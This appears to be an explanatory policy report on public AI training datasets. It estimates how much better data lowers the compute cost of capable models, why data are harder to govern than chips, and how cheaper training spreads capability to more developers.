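# Public AI training datasets: how far they spread dangerous capability, and how to govern them

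## What public training datasets are and why their release is disputed

A public training dataset is a collection of text, code, images or scientific records that anyone may download and use to train an AI model. Charities, universities, companies and government agencies publish them. The largest contain trillions of words from the web; others contain library books, worked answers to questions, or DNA sequences. A dataset's steward maintains it and sets its terms. Some stewards run their datasets as a data commons, a shared resource with rules for access and use. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) proposes this approach as an alternative to proprietary ownership. People dispute the release of public datasets because the same data that helps a university or a small company build a useful model may also help someone else build one with dangerous abilities.

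### From dataset to model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

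The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) calls this whole stage post-training, which also includes safety filtering and reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's preferences between answers are used to adjust the model. Anyone with a copy of the finished parameters can fine-tune them again for their own purposes.

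*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports how much data and computing went into pretraining Soofi S, a model that the German economics ministry paid for. The training data included public datasets such as Nvidia's Nemotron collections, the Allen Institute for AI's Dolma 3 and the European HPLT corpus. The team trained the model first on about 20 trillion tokens of varied text, code and mathematics, then on about 6.6 trillion from a higher-quality mixture with more German, and last on 0.1 trillion meant to teach it to handle very long documents. Training ran from 24 March to 13 May 2026 on up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips in a Munich data centre and used about 253,000 chip-hours.

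Developers measure the computing work of training, or compute, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb puts pretraining compute at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of tokens. Soofi S uses about 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters on each token, so by this rule, pretraining on its 26.7 trillion tokens takes roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Someone who downloaded all of those tokens for free would still have to pay for that compute. But data and compute can partly substitute for each other. A model trained on better-chosen text can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a free dataset can make a capable model cheaper to train.

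### What an open model discloses

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its training data are public. A fully open model also comes with its code and training data. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) classes Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek as open-weight because their developers publish the parameters but withhold most details of the training data's contents and proportions. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMo, Pythia and Apertus among the fully open models.

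*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria about pretraining, taken from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.2 points and the 14 fully open ones averaged 16.1. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because access to code and data both separates the two groups and earns points. The results for individual criteria are more informative. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 gave the size of the training corpus, five adequately explained how the developer had acquired it, and none gave enough information for an outsider to reconstruct it.

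A model described as fully open may not come with all of its training data. Zingg and colleagues count data as open if the developer publishes a large part of them, or a list of web addresses precise enough to rebuild most of the pool. The Soofi team says it will describe its commercially licensed sources only in aggregate. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source AI, accepts sufficiently detailed information about the data in place of the data themselves. A model can therefore be called open source even if the public cannot download its training data.

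### The main kinds of public dataset

Most public text datasets start with Common Crawl, a US charity with about 18 staff that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 and that his family's foundation still mainly funds. Its software visits and saves web pages roughly once a month, and Amazon hosts the archive, now more than 10 petabytes, for free. The August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes uncompressed, and about a third of the addresses were new to the archive (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). Common Crawl cites a Mozilla study in which at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had been trained on filtered versions of its data.

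Much of the value comes from filtering, because a raw crawl is full of duplicates, menus and spam. The best-known filtered version is *FineWeb*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The company cleaned and deduplicated the English part of Common Crawl into 15 trillion tokens, and the dataset has since grown past 18.5 trillion. A dataset list kept at the University of Virginia gives the size of the 15-trillion-token release as 44 terabytes and describes a subset, FineWeb-Edu, of 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier selected for educational quality. By the start of 2025 the FineWeb team felt it had effectively used up Common Crawl's ordinary web pages, so it extracted another 3 trillion tokens from the PDF files in the same archive, according to Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025).

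FineWeb's licence covers the collection but does not grant copyright in the pages, most of whose authors never agreed to their inclusion. Openly licensed datasets avoid this problem by taking only works in the public domain or under permissive licences, which makes them much smaller. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes its collection as the largest open dataset for pretraining; at about two trillion tokens, it is roughly a ninth the size of FineWeb. Other openly licensed datasets include the eight-terabyte Common Pile, from the research group EleutherAI, and Institutional Books, from an initiative at Harvard's law library.

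Post-training collections are smaller still. They consist of questions with good answers, pairs of answers marked to show which one people preferred, or problems whose solutions a program can check. The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 mixture, a widely used example from 2024, has a little under a million entries. However, the boundary between post-training and pretraining data has blurred. The Soofi team, for example, mixed instruction data into the later part of pretraining.

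Biologists built sequence and structure databases for one another, decades before anyone trained a large model on them. GenBank, which the US National Institutes of Health has run since the 1980s, holds tens of trillions of letters of DNA and RNA sequence and exchanges records with partner archives in Europe and Japan. The Protein Data Bank, run by an international partnership, holds more than 200,000 experimentally determined protein structures. Both are free to download. Stewards usually restrict access to records about identifiable people. Tarkowski and Warso's example of such gated sharing is UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on volunteers. Some of this material is dual-use data, meaning data that has legitimate scientific uses but could also help train a model to assist serious harm. For example, a sequence used to design a vaccine may also help someone who wants to alter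 a virus.

### The decline in sharing

Developers now disclose less about their training data than they did a few years ago. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Models whose training data were both disclosed and available made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and earlier, 53.5% in 2024 and just under 40% in 2025. Because these figures measure downloads, some of the fall probably reflects users moving from small models that sort or index text to large ones that write it. Islam and Zaman avoided this problem by comparing successive releases within the same model family, and also found a decline. In 24 comparisons, the disclosure score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed level seven times. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and gave the share of each, but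 its later reports have no equivalent breakdown.

Neither study counts datasets. Organisations that specialise in building datasets have continued to release them, including FinePDFs and Common Corpus. The decline in openness is mainly among model developers, who now disclose less about the data they used.

The reason people give most often is copyright. According to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, the EU and Japan permit training on copyrighted work under certain restrictions while US law is more ambiguous, and both companies and public-interest groups commonly cite the threat of litigation when they publish less. An author can search a published dataset for her own book, but proving that a secret dataset contains it is much harder, so publishing a dataset carries more legal risk than keeping it secret. Zingg and colleagues conclude that legal uncertainty has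 already reduced the supply of open training data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) notes that copyright complaints led to takedowns of the Pile, an influential early dataset from EleutherAI. Longpre and colleagues add that there is also a commercial incentive to restrict access, which grows as models become more valuable. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025) calls the general trend a "data winter", a phrase borrowed from the researcher Stefaan Verhulst.

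Fear of dangerous capabilities plays little part in these explanations. Yet a dataset of fully licensed scientific papers would resolve the copyright objection without addressing the safety objection.

### Why data are harder to control than compute

Governments that want some control over AI development have mostly focused on compute. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) explain in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* that compute is attractive because it is quantifiable and its supply chain is highly centralised. They then describe the properties that make data so different from compute, each of which is also a reason to share data.

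Economists call data non-rival because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A thousand laboratories can train on FineWeb in the same week. Chips are rival, so the processors training Soofi S could not do another customer's work at the same time. A regulator can therefore learn something about how much training can happen at once by counting processors, but would learn almost nothing about it by counting copies of FineWeb.

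Copies of data are also exact and nearly free. The original FineWeb dataset is 44 terabytes, which fits on two large hard drives. Copying an advanced chip, by contrast, requires a type of fabrication plant that only a handful of companies run.

It is also hard to exclude people from using a public dataset. A chipmaker can refuse to ship and a cloud company can close an account, but a steward who takes a dataset offline cannot remove the copies people have already saved. Hausenloy and colleagues also point out that data can travel on ordinary drives or through hidden channels, while a large data centre needs a building and specialised hardware that inspectors can locate.

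The last property is newer. Developers can increasingly synthesise data by having a model write them. Hugging Face made its FineTranslations dataset by translating non-English web pages into English with Google's Gemma 3 model, and InfoQ (2026) reports that in internal evaluations the resulting text worked about as well as FineWeb for training an English-only model. A related technique, distillation, trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. With either technique, a developer may be able to approximate a dataset that its owner withholds, whereas running a chip does not produce another chip. But synthesis needs a capable model to begin with, and a language model cannot simply write down the result of a laboratory measurement that nobody has made.

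Regulating compute has limits too. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably monitor what an installed data centre is doing, and that better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given ability requires. But a government can tighten a compute rule later, whereas a data steward has the most control before release and loses most of it afterwards. This makes the decision to release a dataset unusually important.

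### The dispute

Competition policy generally favours having more firms that can build capable models. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) describes data as both abundant and scarce, because nearly every generative model relies on the open web, but companies that also have access to proprietary data gain an enormous market advantage. On this view, good public datasets reduce an advantage that large companies already hold. Tarkowski and Warso call access to such data a necessary condition for democratising AI, but they warn of a "paradox of open", in which the companies with the most computing power and customers benefit most from what everyone shares.

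Some safety policy relies on supervising developers. It is easier for a regulator to inspect powerful models, test them before release and hold somebody responsible for harm when there are few developers and the regulator knows who they are. Each new developer is another that the regulator must find and persuade, perhaps in a country with other rules, and the least careful developer may set the level of risk for everyone. Hausenloy and colleagues make a related argument, that controlling access to data could slow the growth of models where it would outpace society's ability to manage the risks. Some people worried about safety do not draw this conclusion, because researchers use open data to study what models memorise and to audit what went into them, which they cannot do without access to the corpus.

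For general web text, both positions depend on how much a dataset helps newcomers. The more it helps them, the more it increases competition and the number of developers to supervise. If it hardly helps them, neither side has a strong case. Scientific data may be different because the dangerous records could be a small part of a dataset, so a steward who can separate them out might keep most of the benefit.

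### What a steward has to find out

A decision to release, restrict or withhold a dataset turns on seven questions.

1. How much does the dataset add? The measure is the compute multiplier: how many times more compute a model trained on the old dataset would need to match one trained on the new. A multiplier of two halves the compute needed for the same ability.
2. Who gains, and what could they already do? Capability diffusion is the spread, over time, of the ability to build or run a model of a given power. A release matters most where it carries new people past a capability threshold, a fixed level of ability, such as useful help with a dangerous task, at which a model becomes a public concern.
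3. Does it work to take the hazardous part out? Data filtering, in this sense, means removing chosen material before anyone trains a model on the rest.
4. Which scientific records need protection, and who may use them? Proposals include five Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, that match biological data to access controls, and trusted research environments, secured computing systems in which approved researchers analyse data that they cannot copy out.
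5. Does open data in fact help smaller developers compete, when the chips and the customers stay where they are?
6. Do more developers make AI harder to govern, and by how much?
7. What can anyone still do once the data are public and nobody can recall the copies?

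## Measuring how much a dataset lowers the cost of a capable model

A new public dataset makes training cheaper only if it is better than what developers can already download. The compute multiplier measures this difference, and published estimates for general web text range from about 2 to 12. The estimate of 12 comes from very small models and compares datasets released six years apart. The gain over a strong dataset that is already public is closer to 2.

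### How to measure a compute multiplier

Many dataset comparisons can't isolate the dataset's effect because the models also differ in architecture, settings or compute. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test bench that holds these fixed. A full measurement has five steps.

1. Choose one training recipe (the architecture, the tokenizer, the learning rate and so on) and use it for both datasets.
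2. Pick several compute budgets, say 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP. The same budget can pay for a large model trained on few tokens or a small one trained on many, so train several sizes at each budget and keep the best.
3. Give every model the same tests. A model's error in predicting its own training text won't do, because some text is simply easier to predict.
4. Plot test score against compute on a logarithmic scale, with one curve for each dataset.
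5. Draw a horizontal line at the score of interest. Divide the compute at which the old dataset's curve crosses it by the compute at which the new one's does.

If the old dataset needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach 60% and the new one needs 4 × 10²⁰, the multiplier is 2.5.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C). Training the improved way with C/f(C) operations matches training the old way with C. They use the multiplier for algorithms, but it works equally well for data. A function allows the multiplier to change with the compute budget. A single number describes the gain at every budget only if the two curves are parallel, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains.

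Many studies report only a difference in test scores at one amount of compute. Converting that difference into a compute multiplier requires knowing how fast scores rise with compute. If each doubling of compute adds two points, a three-point lead equals one and a half doublings, or about 2.8 times the compute. If each doubling adds one point, the same lead equals three doublings, or eight times the compute.

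A steward can afford to run small versions of this test before release. Li and colleagues defined five standard training runs, from a 412-million-parameter model that takes 26 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to a 6.9-billion-parameter model that takes 7,300 chip-hours. At $4 per chip-hour, the smallest run costs about $100 and the largest about $29,000. When they compared ten ways of preparing data, scores from the 412-million-parameter models correlated at 0.84 with scores from the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and scores from the 2.8-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.98. Cheap runs are therefore a fair guide to which dataset is better, but a much poorer guide to how much compute it will save a larger developer.

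### Data against recipes, 2019 to 2025

In September 2026 Patel and Han published an experiment applying this method to six years of public datasets, which Gundlach and colleagues cite in the current version of their paper. Patel and Han chose one open training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a web crawl filtered by a sophisticated classifier.

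They used five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and at each one they varied the model size to find the best split between parameters and tokens. They kept the same tokenizer, tuned the learning rate, and ran at least three random seeds for each point on the compute curves. They scored the models with OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in English.

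At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved the model as much as using 12.0 times the compute. For the switch from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one, the equivalent was 3.7 times the compute. On this measure, data contributed about three times as much as recipes. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on recipes hardly mattered, because much of it went into making very large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable across thousands of chips. That kind of progress barely shows up in a run this small, which one H100 could finish in about half a day.

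Most of these datasets are different selections from the same Common Crawl archive. The twelvefold gain therefore mainly measures better extraction and filtering of text that was already public, not the effect of releasing a large body of new material.

The Pile, which combines 22 sources including medical and physics papers, code, court opinions and patents, did much worse than the older and smaller OpenWebText. This estimate relies on extrapolation, but its direction did not surprise Patel and Han, since little in those sources helps with everyday multiple-choice questions. A collection of virology papers could similarly have a multiplier below one on OLMES and still make a model much better at virology, so a steward worried about a particular ability has to use a test of that ability.

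### Why the two gains do not multiply

Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives about 44. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, they found a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because their one-standard-deviation range for the joint gain is about 11 to 20, while the low ends of the separate ranges for data and recipes still multiply to about 26.

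This seems to clash with their other finding that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a simple statistical model that gives each dataset and each recipe a fixed number of points accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. However, that finding only covers points at a single budget. Adding points corresponds to multiplying compute savings only if the curves are straight, parallel lines, and they probably aren't at very low budgets, where every model is close to guessing. For the gain to reach 44, the 2025 combination would have to match the 2019 baseline with only about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a model that small may not be able to take full advantage of either improvement.

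Gundlach and colleagues found the same shortfall among changes to the recipe alone. They started from an LSTM, the type of network that was standard before today's transformers. Multiplying the gains from the individual improvements predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but making all the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. They suggest that parts of a recipe depend on one another, much as a Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time would then exaggerate how much each part contributed.

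The value of a dataset therefore depends on how good the recipient's methods already are. If the 3.7-fold gain from recipes holds on the old data, a developer who already has the 2025 recipe gains about fourfold from the 2025 data (15 divided by 3.7), well short of twelvefold.

### Estimates from larger models

Gundlach and colleagues put the effect of data much lower. They note that most historical web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. They ran no dataset experiments of their own and base this figure on their reading of the results in *DataComp-LM*. They also say that *DataComp-LM* claims a tenfold gain for its own dataset, DCLM-Baseline.

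The main compute savings that Li and colleagues report are a little less than tenfold. Their 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Llama 3 8B on an average of 53 tasks with 6.6 times less training compute. A shorter run beat Llama 2 7B by five points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, with 7 times less compute. Neither ratio isolates the effect of the dataset, because both compare finished models from different developers. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 8B on far more tokens than is efficient for its size, which wastes training compute but makes a model cheaper to run later.

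The factors of three and twelve conflict less than they seem to. The first covers web datasets, mostly from before 2024, and leaves out the strongest newer ones. The second covers six years of improvement and comes from budgets at least ten times smaller.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from Apple, provides a cleaner measurement at the larger scale. It describes over 500 training runs between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP. The researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to practice questions from standard benchmarks, kept the highest-ranked pages and removed test questions from the pool. The resulting data had a multiplier of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 over the unfiltered pool. The ratio of the two suggests that DCLM-Baseline itself had a multiplier of about 2.2 over the pool, which fits the range Gundlach and colleagues give.

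Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia used even more compute to compare datasets. In *Nemotron-CC*, they trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, using about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP per model. In every run, 73% of the text came from the dataset under test, and the remaining 27% was the same across runs. Models trained on the high-quality subset of Nemotron-CC averaged 60.1 on ten benchmarks, compared with 57.8 for the full Nemotron-CC, 57.0 for DCLM and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu.

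These scores are all at one budget, so we can't calculate a multiplier from them. The differences between datasets also vary by benchmark. Two of the ten benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, account for about 60% of the 6.9-point difference between the top and bottom datasets. On RACE, a reading test, FineWeb-Edu scored higher than the high-quality subset.

Tuning matters almost as much as the choice of dataset. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same high-quality Nemotron-CC text as Nvidia, with the same budget. His model scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's, which he attributes to tuning the learning rate. By comparison, the high-quality Nemotron-CC subset's lead over DCLM was 3.1 points.

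### What scale, tests and synthetic text do to the figure

Filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity and junk uses up some of it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions and trained models of increasing size on each. At low compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. For models with at least 330 million parameters, trained for enough passes over the data, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions. The larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words were shuffled into random order.

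Mohri and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated. For the full 240-trillion-token pool, they project that training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text from a standard filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the largest pretraining runs they cite. The Apple experiments show a similar trend at ordinary amounts of compute, with the best share of pages to keep rising from the top 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to the top 30% at 10²³. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) likewise concludes that filtering is useful mainly for removing bad text at scale, and much less for finding a tiny excellent subset. A well-filtered dataset is therefore likely to save small developers a larger share of their compute than it saves large developers.

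The size of a dataset matters more as training runs get longer. OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens are enough for an efficient run at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but a two-trillion-token run would have to repeat them more than 200 times, and the benefit of repetition falls off after about four passes. Su and colleagues estimate that only about 1 trillion of DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens are unique, and 0.2 trillion of FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion, while Nemotron-CC has 4.4 trillion unique tokens. That difference hardly matters in a one-trillion-token test, where the full Nemotron-CC was only slightly ahead of DCLM, but it matters more in long runs. Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC, and it averaged 64.7 against 64.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. A steward who measures only at small training budgets will therefore underrate a very large dataset.

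Easy benchmarks can understate or overstate how much a dataset helps. On four-option questions a model that guesses gets 25%, so small models trained on very different data may all score close to that. The Apple team also found that selecting data to match particular benchmarks raised scores on those benchmarks but somewhat weakened broader abilities. A model with a good average score can still lack simple skills. Allen-Zhu gave models three people's birth years, stated that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and asked them to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. No model, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, reliably beat guessing when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. A multiplier of 2 on school-level questions is therefore weak evidence of how much a dataset helps with a long technical task, dangerous or not.

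The multiplier leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic text. Nvidia used Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to generate about 1.9 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC by rewriting web pages or drawing questions and answers from them. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the writing alone took about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, nearly as much as one of Nvidia's one-trillion-token training runs. The high-quality subset includes question-and-answer pairs, some of them multiple choice, which may partly explain its large lead on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

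Distillation can make the apparent saving much larger. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Someone who downloads a synthetic dataset still benefits from the saving, because somebody else has already trained the teacher, so a steward should count synthetic text as part of what a release adds. Developers who run out of fresh text increasingly turn to such material. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes a regime in which extra compute is used on repeated, paraphrased or distilled tokens.

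### The cost of a model trained on the Common Pile

A steward can learn little from a multiplier without also knowing the price. The price of matching an old model is now trivial. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about 43,000 dollars to train in 2019, with nanochat, which matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for 73 dollars. The essay's guess is that better data accounts for a factor of 8 in that 600-fold fall, and cheaper hardware, better algorithms and software optimisation for the rest. Nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset.

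*The Common Pile v0.1* first tests its openly licensed dataset with a fixed recipe, training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The filtered Common Pile averaged 40.8, against 37.6 for Common Corpus and 43.7 for FineWeb. It beat the other openly licensed datasets but trailed FineWeb, which is ordinary web text. The paper reports that the Common Pile did best on science-heavy tests, but the evidence is thin. It tied with FineWeb on one and led by 0.4 points on MMLU, where both models scored only about four points above guessing.

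The team then trained Comma v0.1-2T, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. The cost of a similar run is easy to estimate.

- **Compute:** 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion is 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.
- **Chip time:** an H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at most. At 34% of that peak, the run takes about 69,000 chip-hours, or 11 days on 256 chips.
- **Price:** at 4 dollars an hour, it comes to roughly 280,000 dollars.

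The 34% utilisation is realistic. Allen-Zhu reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 40,000 H200 chip-hours, which implies almost the same utilisation. He puts the cost of that run at about $100,000, or $2.50 per chip-hour. At that rate, the Comma run would cost about $170,000.

The resulting model is roughly comparable to Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. In the table, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible ending to a passage, and HumanEval tests whether it can write short Python programs, with ten attempts at each.

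| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

Comma is better than Llama 2 at academic questions and code. It is worse at everyday common sense, probably because openly licensed text has few blogs, hobby sites and tutorials. For the two-trillion-token run, the team used its one-trillion-token mixture twice, so the model trained on some sources up to 16 times. A mixture built for the longer run might do better.

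Qwen3 8B, a small model from 2025, is far more capable than Comma and used about 20 times as much training compute. The best models are even further ahead. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on its overall capabilities index, just above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Mohri and colleagues cite 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for frontier pretraining, about 6,000 times what Comma used, though compute explains only part of the gap in capability.

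If a new dataset had a multiplier of 2 over the Common Pile, a developer could reach Comma's level for about 140,000 dollars. But a project costs more than the chip bill for one successful run. The Common Pile team also trained the one-trillion-token version of Comma and at least two more models of that size with different settings. At the same prices, those three runs would add about 420,000 dollars. The team had already done dozens of small runs to decide how much weight to give each source. Because it published its methods as well as its data, a newcomer can copy the mixture and skip many of these experiments.

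Staff may well cost more than chips, since the paper has 27 authors. Comma is also a base model, so turning it into a useful assistant would require post-training, with its own data, compute and specialists. Patel and Han attribute much of the progress of the past two years to reinforcement learning, which a compute multiplier for pretraining data does not measure.

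## Working out who gains and what they could already do

A better public dataset makes training cheaper for everyone, but developers with small budgets gain abilities that others already have, while those with the largest budgets gain new ones. With general web text, most small developers could get the same abilities more easily by downloading a finished model far stronger than any they could afford to train. The main exceptions are scientific data and a few other specialised collections.

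### Two effects of cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes what happens as training gets cheaper. In the paper, a model's performance is p = f(i), where i is the money its developer spends on training compute. As chips and algorithms improve, developers get better performance for the same money, and they need less money to reach a given level of performance.

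The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys a better model, for the richest developers as much as for anyone else.

Pilz and colleagues adapted the idea from a 2020 paper by Tucker and colleagues on data efficiency, and it is easy to apply to datasets. If a new dataset has a compute multiplier of k at every budget, the new curve is f(k × i), as if every developer had k times as much to spend.

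Pilz and colleagues give an example with three actors: a large company, a mid-sized company and an individual. At first none of them can build a model with a certain ability. After one round of improvement the large company can, after another the mid-sized company can, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large company is far ahead again. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in the largest developers' models and to spread later. The delay gives defenders time to prepare, though in some fields, such as biotechnology, defenders with a better model may still be unable to stop an attacker with a weaker one.

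The leaders lose this advantage where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further efficiency gains only help other developers catch up. Some dangerous abilities may also have a practical ceiling. Once a model gives adequate help with a task, a better model may add little.

### Compute at the frontier and below it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide evidence on both effects in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then estimated how much of each score came from training compute, the release period and the developer, and attributed the rest to the individual model. The developer's share covers anything a company does better than others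 with the same compute, including its use of private datasets.

At the frontier, compute explains 80 to 90% of the differences in performance. The best model in the earliest period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2% after a correction for guessing, and the best in the latest period, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6% with an estimated 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues measure such gains in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. By this measure, the extra compute accounts for all of GPT-4.5's lead over Llama 2.

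The compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates, and the one for GPT-4.5 looks high. At 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, it is eight times what Mohri and colleagues cite for frontier pretraining. But even with the lower number, compute would account for about 2.2 of the 2.5 log-odds gain at the same slope. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without these estimates and still found that compute was the main driver.

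By contrast, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell sharply. At the start of 2023, the smallest training run by a major developer that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro took 10²³·¹ FLOP. By the end of the period, the smallest took 10²¹·⁴, a 50-fold fall. At the chip prices used above for Comma, the cost fell from roughly $250,000–420,000 to $5,000–8,000. Including small developers makes the fall nearly 8,000-fold, but one unusual case can distort a record set by the single smallest model to pass.

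Part of the 50-fold fall comes from starting with a larger model rather than from better training from scratch. Nvidia made the later model, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left on the larger model's outputs. The retraining alone would take about 10²¹·⁴ FLOP. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which use much of their compute while answering, and its 15% threshold is low. The study is good evidence that the compute needed for a fixed ability can fall quickly, but it doesn't show how quickly it falls for a dangerous ability.

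Shared data therefore matter more for passing a fixed threshold than for catching the leaders. Suppose a new dataset doubles everyone's effective compute. By the slope above, a model that scored 50% on MMLU-Pro would score about 56%, but the leaders would improve too, and their effective compute would exceed everyone else's by the same ratio as before. The leaders are also increasing their spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the company's spending doubles every six months, matching the one-off gain from the dataset. For someone trying to reach a fixed level, the dataset permanently halves the compute needed.

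### An illustration with a power law

The number of additional actors a dataset brings past a threshold depends on how many have budgets just below it. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of actors who can spend more than b on training is proportional to b⁻ᵃ, a power law with exponent a. This distribution is not based on measured budgets. A low exponent means that large budgets are relatively common and fewer actors have budgets just below any given level.

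If a model past the threshold costs T to train, a dataset with multiplier k reduces the cost to T/k. The number of actors who can afford it rises by a factor of (T/k)⁻ᵃ ÷ T⁻ᵃ, which simplifies to kᵃ. Starting from ten actors above the threshold, the totals become:

| Compute multiplier k | Actors if a = 0.5 | Actors if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 3 | 17 | 30 |
| 12 | 35 | 120 |

The first row is closest to what a new web dataset might add to the strong public ones. The last row uses the gain from six years of improvement, measured on very small models.

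All the newcomers have budgets between T/k and T. If a model has a chip bill of about $280,000, as Comma does, a multiplier of 2 lets in actors who can spend between $140,000 and $280,000. These might include university departments and small companies, and a regulator would struggle to list them. If the model costs $100 million, the same multiplier lets in actors who can spend at least $50 million, and a regulator could probably name most of them.

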